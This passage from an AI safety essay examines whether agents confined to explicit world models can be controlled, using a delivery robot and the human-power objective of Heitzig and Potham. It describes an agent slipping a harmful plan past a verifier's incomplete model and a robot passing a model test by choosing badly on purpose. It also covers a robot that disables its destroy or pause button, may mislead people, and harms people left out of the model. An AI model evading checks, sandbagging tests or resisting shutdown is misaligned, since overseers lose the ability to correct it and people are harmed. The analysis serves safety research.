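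The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a perfect agent turns right when k is 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it turns left when k is 3. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 3/10, and it happens only if the true probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, a switch at 30 narrows that range to 0.296 to 0.306.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

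|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201. For the fire door, the error is at most 0.048 if δ is 0.1, and at most 0.145 if δ is 0.9. With 10,000 pushes, the error is at most 0.014 even if δ is 0.9. So an agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect agent must still have an accurate model if the goals are very long, even though it usually fails at them.

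Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth.

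If real agents resemble those in the theorem, a general agent already has its own model before anyone gives it a readable one. Leaving lids and trolleys out of the readable model doesn't remove what the agent has learned about them.

The same method could help people find out which model an agent uses. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, which may be wrong, instead of the true probabilities. It applies to an agent that pursues its goals well according to that model. Suppose the engineers' model wrongly gives the fire door a 50% chance of opening. A robot that plans only in that model will switch at 50 in 100 pushes, so a robot that switches at 30 must have learned about the door elsewhere. But the test works only if the robot pursues the goals it receives, so a robot could pass by deliberately choosing badly.

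### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A robot could in principle pick its actions from a huge table of good responses and never compare possible futures. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a general agent will look for ways to block its stop button, only that people can't assume it lacks the knowledge needed to do so.

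An agent that only has to achieve something at the next step may not need a model. To open a door now, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent always chooses the best action.

Capable agents may also be ignorant of rare events. Suppose one push in 1,000 makes the fire door fall off its hinges. There is a 90% chance that this never happens in 100 pushes, so a perfect agent always bets on the lower number and the method gives an estimate of zero. Many serious accidents are this rare or rarer. An agent's own model could therefore be good enough to find ways around a restriction but not to avoid accidents.

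*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may make some of its choices at random, if δ is below one half, and it may see only part of the state. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't choose at random, goals with two alternative sequences are enough, whereas the original proof uses goals that combine a very large number of sequences.

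The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After its first choice, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that could observe nothing useful wouldn't need to know how its world works.

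### Three ways to tie an agent to a model

Suppose setting off the fire alarm would empty the corridors and let the delivery robot finish sooner. The engineers' model includes the robot's arm but no alarm. Whether the robot might set off the alarm to save time depends on how it uses the model.

A fixed planning algorithm that gets all its predictions from the engineers' model can't plan to use the alarm to achieve its goal. In that model, raising the arm to the alarm handle uses up a step and gains nothing. The robot could still hit the handle by accident while reaching for a parcel.

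A policy trained from scratch and only inside the model has no information about alarms either. By the theorem, a policy that is good at many long goals there has learned how the simulated office works, and that office has no alarm. Its response to a red handle in its camera image is unpredictable, but it has not learned any reason to pull the handle. This changes if the developers start with a pretrained network, as in one version of the Open Agency Architecture, or let the policy keep learning in the real building.

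A free agent whose plans must pass a check may know exactly what the alarm does. It can propose raising the arm to 1.4 metres beside the stairs and then lowering it. The verifier's model predicts a harmless arm movement, so the plan passes. The agent can do this without intending to deceive, simply by proposing the plan that scores best in its own model.

The verifier could reject any step that has no benefit in the engineers' model. This would catch the arm movement, but it would also reject useful steps whose benefits the model leaves out. The stricter this rule is, the more the free agent behaves like the fixed planner, and the less people gain from the agent's extra knowledge.

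| Design | What it leaves unconstrained | What people have to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed planner | Side effects, and the contents of any learned part of the model | The planner has no other source of predictions. |
| Policy trained inside the model | Responses to anything the model never produced | The policy starts without outside knowledge and stops learning once installed. |
| Free agent with checked plans | How the agent finds plans, and which gaps in the model it uses | The agent can't act without passing the check. |

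The fixed planner gives the strongest control over an agent's reasons for acting. It requires a modular design, with the decision rule separate from the knowledge it uses. A single large neural network that turns camera images into movements does not separate the two.

### A decision rule based on human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) work out a fixed decision rule in detail. Their robot has an explicit world model but no task of its own. It chooses actions that keep many possible goals within people's reach, without trying to learn what anyone wants. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar rule from a list of axioms.

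In the 2026 version, the robot first calculates C, a person's probability of reaching a given goal, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum covers all the goals the person might have. Someone who can reach any of four rooms for certain has 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half of the time, the person has 0 bits. Squaring C makes reliable options count for more.

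The robot then combines everyone's power into a total,

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I),

where the sum covers all the people in the model. (Both formulas use the parameter values from the 2025 experiment.) Suppose a receptionist and a technician can each reach four rooms, so P is 1. The robot could move a cabinet so that the receptionist can reach 64 rooms but the technician is stuck in one. The receptionist would then have 6 bits and the technician 0, and P would fall to −0.02. Even if the receptionist could reach unlimited rooms, P would not rise above 0. The formula therefore prevents the robot from taking away one person's last choices to give another person more.

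Finally, the robot combines these totals over time and over uncertain outcomes, and gives higher-scoring actions a higher probability. It doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the model may be wrong or the formula may miss an important aspect of power. A parameter β controls how strongly it favours high scores. With β = 5, as in the 2025 experiment, each extra bit makes an action 32 times as likely. If only the next moment counted, the robot would still trap the technician about 3% of the time.

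Some useful behaviour follows from this rule without having to be programmed separately. For example, suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and their score for getting what they want falls by 1% with each step of delay. The robot will ask for confirmation once, because that gives a score of 0.964, compared with 0.89 if it obeys at once and 0.958 if it asks twice.

The rule doesn't guarantee that people can switch the robot off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use either button too often or its help makes too large a difference to their power. A robot whose model overrates its usefulness might therefore disable both. The robot might also mislead people about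 each other if this helped them reach their goals.

The 2025 experiment used a small grid with one robot, one simulated person and a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a specified task, at least in a very simple world. The experiment didn't test what happens when the model is wrong or the person is missing. The 2026 paper contains only theory and toy examples.

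### When a person is missing from the model

This objective can protect only the people in the model. If the engineers leave out the technician, moving the cabinet raises P from 2 to 6, so the move becomes the better choice under the same objective that previously ruled it out.

Leaving a person out of the formula for P has the same effect as assuming that they have unlimited power, because a person's term, 2^(−I), approaches zero as their power grows, and a missing person contributes exactly zero. Heitzig and Potham chose this form so that the robot concentrates on the people with the least power. But if a trapped technician is absent from the model, the robot treats them as the person who least needs help.

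Choosing actions partly at random does little to protect against such an error. A four-bit advantage makes the agent about a million times as likely to move the cabinet as to leave it where it is. Randomness helps when two actions have similar scores, but not when an omission makes a harmful action score far higher.

Wrong predictions about people can do similar damage. If everybody in the model can use the stairs, the robot will overestimate the power of someone in a wheelchair and may block the lift. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, particularly of human behaviour, and that deciding who counts as human may be hard in large settings. They call for independent attempts to make the whole system fail.

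### What the constraint costs in capability

An agent confined to a wrong model can't be good at everything. If the engineers' model gives the fire door a 50% chance of opening on each push, the confined robot will bet on at least 50 openings in 100 pushes rather than on fewer. If the true rate is 30%, it will almost certainly have picked the losing side. An unconfined agent could correct the figure from experience, but the confined robot can do so only if the engineers have left that number for it to learn.

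Explicit models don't necessarily make agents less capable. *Tycho* (2026) describes agents that write programs as world models for the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best of three ways to maintain the program scored 9.42 points more than having no world model. The other two scored 4.00 and 6.28 points more, but those gains could have depended on which games were in the test. These agents could revise their models, so the result doesn't show that an agent would benefit from being restricted to a fixed model.

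Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People should use explicit software wherever it works better, but many tasks will remain for learned systems, and somebody will still have to deal with their risks.

General agents have made this objection stronger. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for the evaluation organisation METR and found rapid progress on work relevant to AI research. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some abilities are still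 improving exponentially. Much of the progress is in coding, and nobody has a hand-written world model that would let a classical planner do a day of varied programming.

The advantage may be smaller in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how AI companies use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

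General agents are also weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Learned agents are strongest at tasks with checkable answers, but those are probably also the tasks for which people can most easily write a specification. For such tasks, letting an agent plan freely and checking its plans may lose much less capability than replacing it with a fixed planner.

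In narrow uses with high stakes, people may accept a large loss of capability. Suppose a free robot delivers 12 parcels per shift and seriously injures somebody once in 1,000 shifts, while a confined one delivers eight and injures somebody once in 10,000. The confined robot is the better choice if the owner considers an injury at least as bad as failing to deliver about 4,400 parcels, as a hospital easily might. But an owner who doesn't bear the cost of injuries will choose the free robot, and competitors may have to do the same. Aviation partly avoids this problem because regulators decide which collision avoidance systems an airliner may carry.

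Even a narrow use needs a model that people know how to write. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. This would take enormous advances in microbiology and chemistry, since researchers don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Checking orders against a list of forbidden sequences, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, is far easier.

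Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI systems sold as tools will remain tools. A user can ask the system for the best next action as a robot command, send the command to the robot, and repeat this in a loop. This is a serious problem for a general predictor, because the loop can plan with everything the predictor has learned. It matters much less for a planner with a narrow model and few actions. A loop around the ACAS X table, for example, would still produce only advice about climbing and descending.
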